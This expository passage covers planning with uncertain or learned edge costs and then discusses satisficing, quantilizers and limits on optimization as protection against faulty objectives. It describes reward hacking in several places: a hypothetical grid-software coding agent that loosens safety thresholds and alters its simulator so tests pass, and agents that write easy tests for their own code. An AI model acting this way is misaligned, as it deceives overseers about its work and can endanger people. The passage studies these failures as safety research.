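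U\* / L\*, which Weiss and colleagues call the tightest factor, is the tightest only among those found by dividing an upper limit by L\*. Comparing a plan P only with the other plans can give a smaller factor. If P is the cheapest plan, its ratio is 1. Otherwise another plan is cheapest, and C\* is at least the smallest lower limit among the other plans. For S, B, G that limit is 8 and the plan's own upper limit is 11, so its true factor is at most 11/8, or 1.375. Dividing by L\* gives the larger factor 11/7 because it uses both the upper and lower limits of S, B, G, which cannot cost 11 and 7 at once. A planner can find the smallest lower limit among the other plans by removing each edge of P in turn and searching again under the lower limits, since every other route without loops leaves out at least one edge of P.

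### Tightening only the estimates that matter

Running the slowest estimator on every edge can take far longer than the search itself. BEAUTY, which Weiss, Felner and Kaminka (2022) introduced in *A Generalization of the Shortest Path Problem*, computes L\* with fewer slow estimates. It is a uniform-cost search (A\* with a heuristic of zero) that adds up lower limits instead of costs. When it reaches a state by a new edge, it runs that edge's estimators from fastest to slowest and stops as soon as the new path can't beat the best known path to the state, because slower estimators can only raise the edge's lower limit.

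In the example, BEAUTY already has a path to A with a lower limit of 4 when it evaluates the detour through B. The first estimate for the edge from B to A gives the detour a lower limit of 3 + 2 = 5, so BEAUTY skips that edge's second estimate and uses nine of the ten estimates overall. An anytime version uses eight. It first searches with only the fastest estimators and fully estimates the plan it finds. It then searches again, running slower estimators only on paths whose lower limits are still low enough to affect the result.

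BEAST computes U\*, which is harder to do with little estimation. A high upper limit doesn't rule out a path, because a slower estimator might lower it. BEAST therefore adds the upper limit of the path so far to the *lower* limit of the new edge, and stops estimating the edge if this sum is too high. Running BEAUTY first also helps. In the example, BEAUTY returns a plan with an upper limit of 11, so U\* can't exceed 11. BEAST reaches B with an upper limit of 5, and the edge to H adds at least 7. The sum is at least 12, so BEAST can discard that edge without running the slower estimator.

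Weiss and colleagues tested BEAUTY on 914 planning problems with three estimators per edge. They compared it with a search that always runs the most accurate estimator.

| Method | Most accurate estimates used | Expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most accurate | 100% | 100% |
| BEAUTY | 61% | 100% |
| Anytime version, up to 2 rounds | 46% | 183% |
| Anytime version, up to 10 rounds | 45% | 850% |

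The anytime version saves time only when estimates are slow. If estimation takes ten times as long as the search, halving the estimation time and doubling the search time cuts the total by 36%. The averages also depend heavily on one domain, Barman, which supplied 495 of the problems.

On 891 similar problems, BEAST used 43% fewer of the most accurate estimates than the search that always runs them. Adding the threshold from BEAUTY's plan cut the remainder by 35% on average, with savings from almost nothing to 98%. The factor U\* / L\* averaged 1.53 and ranged from 1.03 to 2.47. These factors are weak evidence about real estimators, because the experiment's cost ranges came from multiplying the original action costs by small whole numbers.

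### Certifying a plan from another search

The proof holds for any plan, however the planner found it. Weiss and colleagues give the example of the plan S, B, H, whose upper limit of 13 yields a factor of 13/7. A user can therefore run weighted A\* or focal search on best-guess costs, add up the upper limits along the returned plan, and divide the sum by L\*.

Any lower bound on L\* can serve as the denominator. During a search on the graph of lower limits, f_min never exceeds L\* if the heuristic is admissible for those limits, so the user can stop that search early, divide by the current f_min and accept a larger factor. In the example, with a heuristic of zero, f_min is 3 after the search expands S, 4 after it expands B and 7 after it expands A. The proven factor for S, A, G falls from 3.33 to 2.5 and then to 1.43.

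If a bounded-suboptimal planner searches the graph with every cost set to its upper limit, then u(P) ≤ w · U\*, and the true suboptimality factor is at most w · U\* / L\*. As in the percentage formula, the planner's factor w is multiplied by a factor for the cost uncertainty. If every upper limit is the same multiple of its lower limit, U\* / L\* equals that multiple, and the ranges give the same bound as the percentage formula.

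Separate ranges give a tighter bound than a single percentage when some edges are more certain than others. Suppose a familiar road takes between 9 and 11 minutes and an unfamiliar one takes between 8 and 16. A single percentage has to cover the wider range, which gives a factor of 2. With separate ranges, U\* is 11 and L\* is 8, so the factor for the familiar road is 11/8 = 1.375.

### Where the limits come from

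Engineering knowledge sometimes supplies the cost limits directly. Weiss and colleagues suggest planning drone flights this way, since several methods can turn wind predictions into upper and lower limits on the energy each flight segment uses. A regression model, however, normally returns a single number, so a range around it has to come from data and contains the true cost only with some probability.

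For the factor to be valid, the lower limit must hold for the lowest-cost plan Q and the upper limit for the returned plan P. The upper limit is more likely to fail, because the planner tends to choose plans whose costs are underestimated. The simplest remedy is to make the ranges wide enough to all hold at once. If each of 10,000 roads has a range with a 5% chance of being wrong, about 500 ranges will be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all of them, a developer can allow each a 0.0005% chance of being wrong. With normally distributed errors, this widens each range from about 2 standard errors on either side to about 4.6.

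### Error radii for a calibrated simulator

Matsypura and colleagues, who correct a biased traffic simulator by sharing measured differences between similar roads, also derive an error radius for each corrected cost. This makes the lower limit ĉ(e) − β(e) and the upper limit ĉ(e) + β(e). Let σ(e) be the standard error of the measured difference between road e and the simulator, and suppose the calibration weights each road by 1/σ(e)². With m roads, all the radii hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ if

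β(e) = ½ · √λ · B · σ(e) + τ(e) · √(2 · log(2m/δ)).

The first term covers the error introduced by averaging over similar roads when they need different corrections. The second term covers random measurement noise, where τ(e) is the noise that remains after averaging and is never larger than σ(e). Raising the smoothing strength λ reduces the noise but increases the error from averaging.

The number B is an assumption about the simulator. If b_e is the correction that road e really needs and s(e, e′) is the similarity of two roads, the method requires

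Σ s(e, e′) · (b_e − b_e′)² ≤ B²,

where the sum runs over pairs of roads. A simulator that is 100 minutes too low on every road satisfies this with B = 0, because the differences are all zero. If two roads have a similarity of 1 and need corrections of 2 minutes and none, B must be at least 2.

Nobody knows the true corrections, so the user has to choose B. If B is too small, the radii are too, and the guarantee fails without any sign. For example, roadworks missing from the simulator could add 30 minutes to one road while the simulator stays accurate on all the neighbouring roads. The method would then apply the neighbours' correction of zero to that road. Only measurements on that road would reveal the problem.

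The radii can also be very wide. In one set of experiments, road costs averaged about 50, single measurements had a standard deviation of 30, and each measured road had 20 measurements, so σ(e) was about 6.7. On a map with 1,000 roads and δ = 0.05, the noise term would be about 31 if smoothing did not reduce it. Reducing it to 5 would take about 760 measurements per road. The calibrated costs may be much more accurate than the radius implies, since it has to cover the worst error on the whole map, but a certificate can use only the radius.

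The derivation also assumes independent noise with a known limit on its spread, and mean costs that stay the same while measurement goes on.

### Measuring until one route is proven best

Matsypura and colleagues use the radii to decide when to stop measuring. Their procedure starts with a simulator and no real data:

1. Measure each road on the simulator's best route once.
2. Recalibrate the costs and compute every radius.
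3. Find the route P with the lowest estimated cost. Among all other routes, find the competitor R with the smallest lower limit.
4. If the upper limit of P is at most the lower limit of R, stop and return P.
5. Otherwise measure the road with the largest ratio of noise variance to number of measurements, and go back to step 2.

Suppose P has an estimated cost of 20 and a total radius of 1.5, and R has an estimated cost of 24 and a total radius of 2. The upper limit of P is 21.5 and the lower limit of R is 22, so the procedure stops and returns P, which is the lowest-cost route with probability at least 1 − δ. Checking after every measurement doesn't add to the risk of error, because the radii in this version are slightly wider so that they hold in all rounds at once.

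A road with no measurements gets an infinite radius. The calibration still predicts its cost from similar roads, but with no limit on the error. Any competitor that includes such a road has a lower limit of minus infinity, so the procedure can't stop until it has measured every road on every alternative route. Step 5 measures unmeasured roads first, including roads that no sensible route would use. A known minimum, such as a free-flow travel time, would give these roads a finite lower limit and could let the procedure stop much sooner.

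The stopping rule also adds the radii of P and R's shared roads to both totals, even though errors on those roads cancel. This can delay stopping considerably.

The proven limit on the number of measurements grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference in cost between the best and second-best routes, so halving Δ quadruples the limit. If two routes tie for best, the procedure may never stop, so the paper suggests accepting a route once its upper cost limit is within ε of the competitor's lower limit. A user who wants a factor w could instead stop when the upper limit of P is at most w times the lower limit of R, the comparison that gave 11/8 in the earlier example.

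In tests on the two traffic networks, there were always at least ten routes between the start and goal. Over five runs, the procedure needed substantially fewer measurements than choosing roads at random to identify the best route with the same confidence. Random choice is a weak baseline when unmeasured roads have infinite radii. On a map with 1,000 roads, random choice takes about 7,500 measurements on average to reach every road once, while the active procedure needs about 1,000.

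A robot can also measure costs by moving around. In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026) set each move's search weight to its average observed cost minus a confidence radius, or to a known minimum if that is higher. Moves that the robot has rarely tried get low weights, so it tries them. This can correct overestimates such as the 25 minutes predicted earlier for a ten-minute shortcut. With a radius of 20, the robot would plan as if the shortcut took 5 minutes, drive it and learn the true time. The method gives untried moves a finite radius, which is enough to guide exploration, but treating the resulting weight as a proven lower limit on cost would need separate justification.

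### Conformal limits for routes

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into ranges for new predictions. The developer holds back n roads with known costs and records the model's absolute error on each. Each range's radius is the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 roads and α = 0.1, it is the 90th smallest. If that error is 3 minutes, the range for a new road is the prediction plus or minus 3 minutes.

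Coverage is the probability that a range contains the true value. Here it is at least 1 − α, even for a poor model, if the new road is exchangeable with the held-back ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is an average over roads, so coverage can be lower for some types of road. For example, if coverage is 100% on main roads, which make up 80% of roads, and 50% on tracks, which make up the other 20%, overall coverage is 90%.

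Adding up the ranges along a route doesn't preserve their coverage. With ten roads at 90% each, the chance that at least one range misses the true cost can be as high as 100%, so the summed range has no guaranteed coverage. With 99% ranges, the sum has at least 90% coverage for a fixed route, but it is usually far too wide because errors on different roads partly cancel.

Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conformalized Interval Arithmetic with Symmetric Calibration*, calibrate on whole routes instead. They sum the signed errors along each route and take the absolute value of the total. Few routes consist entirely of roads with known costs, so they assign each road outside the training data to a calibration set or a test set with equal probability. On any route, the total error over the calibration roads then has the same distribution as the total over the test roads, so the first can be used to calibrate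 the second.

The proof assumes that the routes are exchangeable and share no roads. If each route overlaps with at most 2% of the others, the guarantee drops by two percentage points. The method was tested with 2,000 routes on each of two road networks. Coverage was close to its target in Chicago, which has 2,150 road segments, and slightly below it in Anaheim, which has 858 segments and more overlap between routes. Calibrating on random sets of roads was much less reliable, because roads on shortest paths differ from roads in general.

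Even if the upper limits have valid coverage for each fixed route, that coverage doesn't extend to the route with the smallest limit. In the optimizer's curse example, 100 routes all cost 10 and have independent prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1. Adding 1.645 to each prediction gives an upper limit that holds for any fixed route 95% of the time. The planner picks the route with the lowest limit. Because the routes all cost the same, that limit holds only if all 100 do, which has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Real routes share roads and differ in cost, so coverage normally falls by less, but the 95% figure still doesn't apply to the chosen route.

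Luo and Zhou acknowledge that choosing the route with the smallest upper limit undermines their guarantee. Their test routes also came from an optimizer, but it minimised predicted cost and treated calibration and test roads alike. A developer can therefore calibrate a planner's own choices, as long as the planner doesn't choose by the calibrated limits. The developer can also measure the chosen route again. New measurements are independent of the errors that led to the choice, so an upper limit based on them has its stated coverage. If this limit and the lower limit on Q each fail 5% of the time, the resulting factor holds with probability at least 90%.

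In *Enhanced Route Planning with Calibrated Uncertainty Set*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025) plan with conformal limits on the costs of individual roads. Their graph neural network predicts a mean and two quantiles for each road, and a conformal correction widens or narrows the range between the quantiles. The planner then finds the route with the smallest total upper limit, which attains U\*. The coverage guarantee applies to roads on average, not to the chosen route.

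The test used Chicago traffic data, with traffic volume as the cost and a target of 95%. The network needs placeholder values for roads with unknown costs, and these values came from either the overall average or neighbouring roads.

| Source of the upper limits | Coverage, overall average | Route cost, overall average | Coverage, neighbours | Route cost, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same range for every road | 50.1% | 138.78 | 50.0% | 159.39 |
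| Quantiles, no correction | 93.9% | 137.38 | 95.0% | 156.47 |
| Quantiles with conformal correction | 95.1% | 137.31 | 95.1% | 156.52 |

The correction brought coverage up to its target but barely changed the cost of the routes, lowering it by 0.05% in one setting and raising it slightly in the other. The standard deviations, between 17 and 20, are far larger than these differences, although they may mostly reflect variation between trips. Even the first method came within 2% of the others, although it puts the same limit on every road and so picks the route with the fewest roads.

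### When only a few edges are at their worst

Planning with upper limits assumes that every edge on a route has its maximum cost. Suppose a route has 20 roads, each with an independent 10% chance of a five-minute delay. The upper limit allows for 100 minutes of delay, but the chance that more than five roads are delayed is about 1%. In 2003, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a less conservative version, which assumes that at most Γ edges exceed their usual cost. In the example, setting Γ = 5 allows for 25 minutes of delay.

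Let d(e) = u(e) − l(e), and let l(e) stand for the usual cost. The planner minimises l(P) plus the sum of the Γ largest values of d on P. This total isn't a sum of fixed edge costs, because the effect of one edge depends on the others. However, for any number θ of at least 0, the sum of the Γ largest values is at most

Γ · θ + Σ max(d(e) − θ, 0),

where the sum runs over the edges of P. The two are equal when θ is the Γ-th largest value of d on the route, or zero if the route has fewer than Γ edges. For a fixed θ, the planner can therefore give each edge the cost l(e) + max(d(e) − θ, 0), run an ordinary search, and add Γ · θ. Only zero and the values of d that occur in the graph need trying. With n edges, this means at most n + 1 searches, a figure that Arief and colleagues also cite from earlier work.

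With Γ = 1 and the narrowest ranges in the graph with goals G and H, θ can be 0, 1 or 2, and the three searches give totals of 10, 10 and 9. The best route is S, B, G, whose total of 9 is its lower limit of 7 plus one increase of 2. With Γ = 2, that route's total rises to 11, so the planner switches to S, A, G, which has a total of 10.

The limit holds only if Γ is large enough. The true costs in the example put both edges of S, B, G above their lower limits, so that route costs 10, above the limit of 9. A storm that slows every road at once would also break the assumption. The method suits independent delays that occur after the planner chooses a route. It is less suitable for errors in learned costs, because these exist before the choice and influence it.

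## Satisficing and bounded loss as limits on agents

When a learned cost is far too low for one plan, a planner that minimizes predicted cost tends to find that plan. If a designer can neither correct nor bound the error, the remaining option is an agent that pursues low predicted costs less strongly. The oldest idea of this kind is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon described in 1956. A satisficing agent accepts the first option that meets a set standard, as when someone selling a car takes the first offer above €5,000 without waiting for a better one.

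### Accepting any plan within a budget

The planning counterpart is bounded-cost search, which accepts any plan within a fixed budget. Gilon and colleagues derived DPS from an algorithm of this kind, called potential search. Like DPS, it expands the state with the largest potential, but with the budget in place of w · f_min:

(budget − g(n)) / h(n).

On the five-town map with a budget of 12, town A has a potential of 9 / 4 = 2.25 and town B has 5 / 2 = 2.5. The planner expands B, finds the goal at a cost of 9 and stops after two expansions. With a budget of 7, it discards B immediately because B's f is 9. It then expands A and C and discards the plan that costs 11. This leaves OPEN empty, which proves that no plan costs 7 or less. Because the budget is fixed, the potentials never change, so the planner doesn't have to re-sort OPEN as DPS does.

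If the edge costs are learned, the budget limits a plan's predicted cost. When no prediction is more than 20% below the true cost, a plan within a predicted budget of 60 has a true cost of at most 60 / 0.8 = 75. A user who can't spend more than 60 should therefore set the budget at 48. Unlike the bound for a factor w, this bound doesn't depend on the cheapest plan, so overestimates can't invalidate it. They can only make the planner report that no plan fits the budget when one does.

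### Saving time and distrusting the objective

People stop searching early to save time and memory, which is why bounded-suboptimal planners exist. They also stop early when they don't trust the objective and suspect that an extremely good score comes from a mistake in it.

Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. The agent is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This improves its score but raises the risk of a serious blackout.

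A suboptimality factor under ĉ saves search time but doesn't protect against this kind of mistake. It caps a plan's predicted cost, and never rejects a plan for having a suspiciously low predicted cost. In the earlier example, one of the 1,001 routes costs 1,000 but has a predicted cost of 9, and the rest cost 10. The bad route is the only one that gets a certified ratio of 1.

At w = 1.2, every route qualifies, and picking one uniformly at random would give an average cost of about 11. Weighted A\* instead returns whichever plan its priorities lead to, so no probability argument applies to its choice. Focal search can expand states in random order, but this doesn't make every permitted plan equally likely.

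### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent whose random choice does carry a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design, which she called a quantilizer. It needs a base distribution, which gives each action a probability. This could be the probability that a human would take that action. For a planner, the actions can be whole plans, and the quantilizer chooses as follows:

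1. Sort the plans by predicted cost, lowest first.
2. Go down the list until the plans so far have a total base probability of q. If the last plan would exceed q, count only part of its probability.
3. Pick one of these plans at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

With q = 1, the agent follows the base distribution. As q approaches zero, the agent comes closer to always picking the plan with the lowest predicted cost among those the base distribution allows. When several plans tie at the cut-off, Taylor's definition permits any order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

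Let p₀(a) be the base probability of plan a, and p_q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Step 3 divides the counted probability by q, so

p_q(a) ≤ p₀(a) / q.

If true costs are never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

E_q[c] = Σ p_q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p₀(a) · c(a) = E₀[c] / q,

where E₀ and E_q are the averages under the base distribution and the quantilizer. The proof makes no assumption about the accuracy of ĉ. Even if someone chose the predictions to do as much harm as possible, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would pay on average at most ten times what the base distribution pays.

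The table applies this to the 1,001 routes, with every route equally likely under the base distribution.

| Rule | Chance of the bad route | Average true cost | Bound E₀[c] / q |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0.1% | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.2% | 12.0 | 22.0 |
| q = 0.1 | 1.0% | 19.9 | 110 |
| q = 0.01 | 10.0% | 109 | 1,099 |
| Lowest predicted cost | 100% | 1,000 | none |

In this example, a smaller q only raises the expected cost, because the predictions contain no useful information. Suppose instead that 100 of the ordinary routes cost 5 and the other 900 cost 20. The model predicts all of these correctly, but predicts 4 for the route that costs 1,000. The base distribution now has an expected cost of 19.5, and the minimizer still incurs 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of 14.9, because it nearly always takes a route that costs 5. With q = 0.01, its expected cost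 is 104.

A uniform choice among the plans within a factor w is also a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of all plans that qualify. But w doesn't directly control this share. In the original example, lowering w from 1.2 to 1.1 cuts the share from 100% to 0.1%, which raises the bound from 11 to 11,000. Setting q directly avoids this problem.

### What the base distribution has to rule out

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works with a more precise version of the bound. He separates the true objective into the part the agent can see and a hidden part. For costs, the hidden part is c(a) − ĉ(a), the amount by which the model underestimates the plan. If this is never negative and averages k under the base distribution, then

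E_q[c] ≤ E_q[ĉ] + k/q.

For the 1,001 routes, k is the mean error of 0.99, and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average predicted cost of 9.99. The bound is therefore 9.99 + 9.9 = 19.9, which equals the actual average cost. The simpler bound of 110 is much looser because it multiplies the whole cost by ten, including the part the model predicts correctly.

*When to use quantilization* explains why k may be small in practice. People who write down an objective may leave out some possible failures, but they are less likely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Behaviour copied from them should therefore have few hidden costs, even if nobody can list them.

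The guarantee weakens if the model can also overestimate costs. Overestimates of up to m add m · (1 − q) / q to the bound, which is 18 when m = 2 and q = 0.1. The bound grows because overestimated plans lower the average hidden cost under the base distribution, which hides underestimated plans. Carey shows that if overestimates have no limit, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and only copying the base distribution keeps one.

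Carey also shows that when a model's underestimates have a known limit but its overestimates don't, either the minimizer or the base distribution has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between. The minimizer's true cost is at most the lowest predicted cost plus the known limit. A developer who has valid limits on the errors should therefore plan with those limits. A quantilizer suits a developer who doesn't know how bad the worst underestimate might be but has good reason to trust the base distribution.

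Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games with deliberately faulty objectives. In Hopper, for example, a one-legged robot was supposed to travel forwards, but its measured reward was how far it leaned. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring human attempts. They outperformed a trained optimizer in all three games because the optimizer exploited the faulty objective each time. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than an agent that imitated all the human attempts, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than such an agent.

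The experiment had only five runs per setting, and the quantilizers only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes. A small q also discards most of the data. Video Pinball had 380 recorded attempts, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would learn from about four of them.

### Repeated decisions

The bound covers a single choice. If an agent quantilizes each of T decisions separately, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1%. Under the base distribution, the chance is one in ten billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take each action with a probability of 10%, which raises the chance to one in 100,000.

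The factor stays at 1/q if each decision has its own cost and earlier choices affect neither that cost nor the later options. We can then apply the bound to each decision and add up the results. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions under a "cost independence" assumption. Its algorithm finds the policy in polynomial time, so the computation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

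When harm builds up over several steps, the agent can quantilize once over complete plans. This keeps the factor at 1/q but leaves little room for optimization at each step. If a ten-step plan may become at most ten times as likely, and the agent spreads that increase evenly across the steps, it can discard only the worst-rated 21% of actions at each step.

### Choosing the base distribution and q

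The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. Even a uniform choice among all routes depends on how the map divides the world into routes. If the bad route had 100 near-identical versions instead of one, they would make up 9% of all routes. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then choose one of them 91% of the time, with an average cost of 910.

Records of experienced drivers' routes are a better base for route planning. If drivers took the bad route once in 100,000 trips, the same quantilizer would take it at most once in 10,000, and its average cost would be about 10.1. It would never take the unused forest track from the earlier delivery example, however short the model's estimate of its length. But it would also never try a useful shortcut that no driver had used.

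A base distribution of human behaviour may also make an agent less likely to hand its task to a more dangerous one. MIRI notes that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would probably meet the satisficer's standard. If people almost never do anything like this, a quantilizer is unlikely to either. However, Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions in the base distribution often have extremely good or bad results.

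Choosing q is just as difficult. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one. The apple taken is very likely safe even if nobody knows which one is rotten, but the user still has to estimate the expected harm and decide how much risk to accept. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when an agent could adjust such a threshold itself.

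Trial runs can mislead the user. In the example with routes that cost 5 and 20, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a 60% chance of completing 50 trips without taking the bad route. Each of those trips would cost 5, compared with a typical 20 under the base distribution. The user might conclude that a smaller q is safe, but reducing q to 0.01 would raise the average cost to 104.

### Aiming for a range instead of an extreme

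A quantilizer still ranks actions by a single score and prefers the better ones. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent with no score to maximise. The user specifies a set of acceptable totals, called an aspiration, for one or more quantities. For example, an agent could aim to buy exactly ten apples or oranges in total, for at most €1 each. Buying more fruit for the same money would not be an improvement.

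The agent needs a model of how likely each outcome of each action is. It works backwards from the end to find which expected totals are possible from each state. After each action, the agent adjusts the aspiration to what happened and carries it over to the next state.

Suppose an agent aims for an expected fuel use of exactly 10. An action uses 4 units and then leads to one of two states, X or Y, with equal probability. The agent can use between 2 and 6 further units from X, and between 4 and 12 from Y. The expected total can therefore range from 4 + 3 = 7 to 4 + 9 = 13. The target of 10 is halfway along this range, so the agent will aim for the halfway point in whichever state it reaches, 4 further units from X or 8 from Y. These average 6, which brings the expected total to 10.

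With several quantities, the possible totals form a many-sided shape instead of a range. To avoid computing the whole shape, the algorithm uses a simpler shape inside it, whose corners are the expected totals of a few reference policies (one more than the number of quantities). If the user's aspiration overlaps this simpler shape, the algorithm is certain to fulfil it. The preparation time grows linearly with the number of possible state transitions. The method requires a finite problem in which the agent can never return to an earlier state.

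Many policies usually fulfil the same aspiration, so Dima and colleagues choose among them using safety criteria that favour conservative behaviour. The aspiration alone may give little protection, because it constrains the expected total under the agent's model. Suppose an agent on the 1,001 routes aims for an expected predicted cost between 9.5 and 10.5. If it takes the bad route half the time, its average predicted cost is 9.5, which is within the range, but its average true cost is 505. Requiring each route to have a predicted cost in that range would exclude the bad route, because 9 is too low. A satisficer with only an upper limit would accept that route.

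### Small errors everywhere, and agents that change themselves

Stronger optimization is not always dangerous, because an agent can maximize an objective with little loss if the objective is nearly right for every possible course of events. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) consider an agent that receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies utility that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The largest possible total discounted utility is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

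If the agent's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, its estimate of any policy's total is wrong by at most ε / (1 − γ). As with the regret limit for learned edge costs, the errors on the chosen policy and on the best one can add up, so choosing the policy with the highest estimate costs the agent at most

2ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. But ε must cover the worst error anywhere. In the 1,001-route example that error is 991, so this limit on the loss is useless there.

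The main question in the paper is what happens when agents can modify themselves. For a perfect maximizer with a slightly wrong utility function, this adds nothing to the worst-case loss, because the agent never makes a change that looks harmful by its own estimate. The result is very different for an agent whose utility function is correct but whose choices can each fall short of the best by up to ε. After t steps, its loss can be as large as

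min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

Because of discounting, this limit grows tenfold about every 22 steps when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, and it reaches 10, the largest possible total, by step 67. A change that ruins everything 66 steps from now lowers the agent's current estimate of its total by less than 0.01, so an agent that tolerates losses of 0.01 may accept it.

An agent that accepts anything within ε of the best fits this description, so satisficing can introduce a danger that maximising doesn't have. But this is a worst-case result, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would deteriorate this badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, and that nobody can correct it.

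### What caution costs

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts the reasoning behind satisficers and quantilizers, which is that finding a way to exploit an objective takes more optimization than doing the task properly. But it predicts that neither design will be worth using, because both restrict all of an agent's planning, not just the harmful part. It also notes that most methods of limiting optimization have not been tested in a frontier system.

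Suppose 1,000 plans have costs that are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and the model predicts them all perfectly, so a quantilizer's protection is unnecessary. The best plan costs 6.76 on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses plans that cost about 8.25 on average, or 22% more. With q = 0.01, the increase is about 9%.

Quantilizers lose more performance on tasks that require rare actions, because the inequality p_q(a) ≤ p₀(a) / q limits the probability of good actions as much as bad ones. If the base distribution produces a working solution once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 succeeds at most once in 100,000. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people can already do reasonably well, but offer little for the discoveries that many people hope advanced AI will make.

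Marklund and colleagues reply that, with a faulty objective, the right amount of restriction can produce better results than either extreme. They analyse an agent that maximises

λ · (expected measured reward) − (divergence from a baseline).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the agent's choice probabilities differ from those of a safe but unskilled baseline. The agent picks each plan with a probability proportional to its baseline probability times e^(−λĉ), so a larger λ means stronger optimization. The table shows the result for the example in which routes cost 5, 20 or 1,000.

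| λ | Chance of the bad route | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 19.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 17.9 |
| 1 | 2.6% | 31.3 |
| 5 | 59.7% | 599 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 996 |

A little optimization lowers the average cost, but more optimization raises it sharply. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can give about the true objective, some measured objective and some λ do better than the baseline. The theorem gives no method for finding them and no estimate of the improvement. Marklund and colleagues also concede that restricting an agent limits the value it can produce.

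Their case against unrestricted optimization relies on another theorem. Under its conditions, a fully capable agent is safe only if the designer supplies an enormous amount of information about what people want. The basic version assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but still assumes that knowing one group's value reveals nothing about another's. Real preferences have much more structure, so the designer might need to supply far less information.

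Another option is to restrict the agent only where its predictions are unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the one that a learned reward model scores highest is chosen. The probability of choosing any answer is at most N times its base probability, so best-of-N has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The paper's method subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look unusual compared with the model's typical output. The penalty is small for good answers that look typical, but the method works only if the penalty lowers the scores of the answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

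The DeepMind paper gives a more hopeful assessment of limiting how far ahead an agent's training rewards it for planning. It cites 2025 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a language-model agent writes tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training can teach the agent to write easy tests so that its code will pass. Training in the experiments prevented this by judging each step separately, with an overseer rating whether the step seemed sensible. This is the only method that the paper's discussion of limited optimization describes as tested in frontier systems. It too can reduce performance, by leaving an agent worse at long-term planning.

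Other recent experiments with language models apply satisficing only to secondary goals. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets a minimum score for qualities such as harmlessness and optimises the main objective. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) likewise requires a model's reasoning to reach a minimum safety score, since maximising that score could make answers too cautious to be useful. The paper reports large safety gains with no loss of reasoning performance.

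These results show that a threshold can be added with little loss on the main objective, but they don't test whether satisficing protects against a faulty objective. Both methods rely on the learned safety score and continue to optimise the main objective. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its method depends on the quality of the safety score. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4 judged about 90% of the answers above the chosen threshold to be harmless, so about one in ten met the threshold but were still harmful by GPT-4's judgement.

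## Language-model agents that search with learned costs

An agent built on a language model can plan by listing several possible actions, scoring them and expanding the most promising one. This is how A\* searches, except that here a model usually supplies the actions, edge costs and heuristic. Several systems from 2023 and 2024 are named after A\*, but most of them keep little of its cost guarantee.

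### From tool calls to a search tree

Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, describes how such tasks fit the usual form of a search problem. In tool use, a state is the task description followed by the calls chosen so far, and an action adds one more call. In multi-step reasoning, an action adds a line of working, and the goal is a correct final answer.

Suppose a user wants to buy a four-room townhouse in Pittsburgh below a maximum price. A correct plan has six calls: set the location, choose buying over renting, set the home type, set the number of rooms, set the maximum price, and start the search. If the agent considers ten calls at every step, there are a million possible plans of this length.

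Because each state contains its whole history, the same calls in a different order lead to a different state. The three calls for type, rooms and price can come in any order, so the tree contains six versions of the same search. But only one path leads to each state, so the planner never has to re-expand a state.

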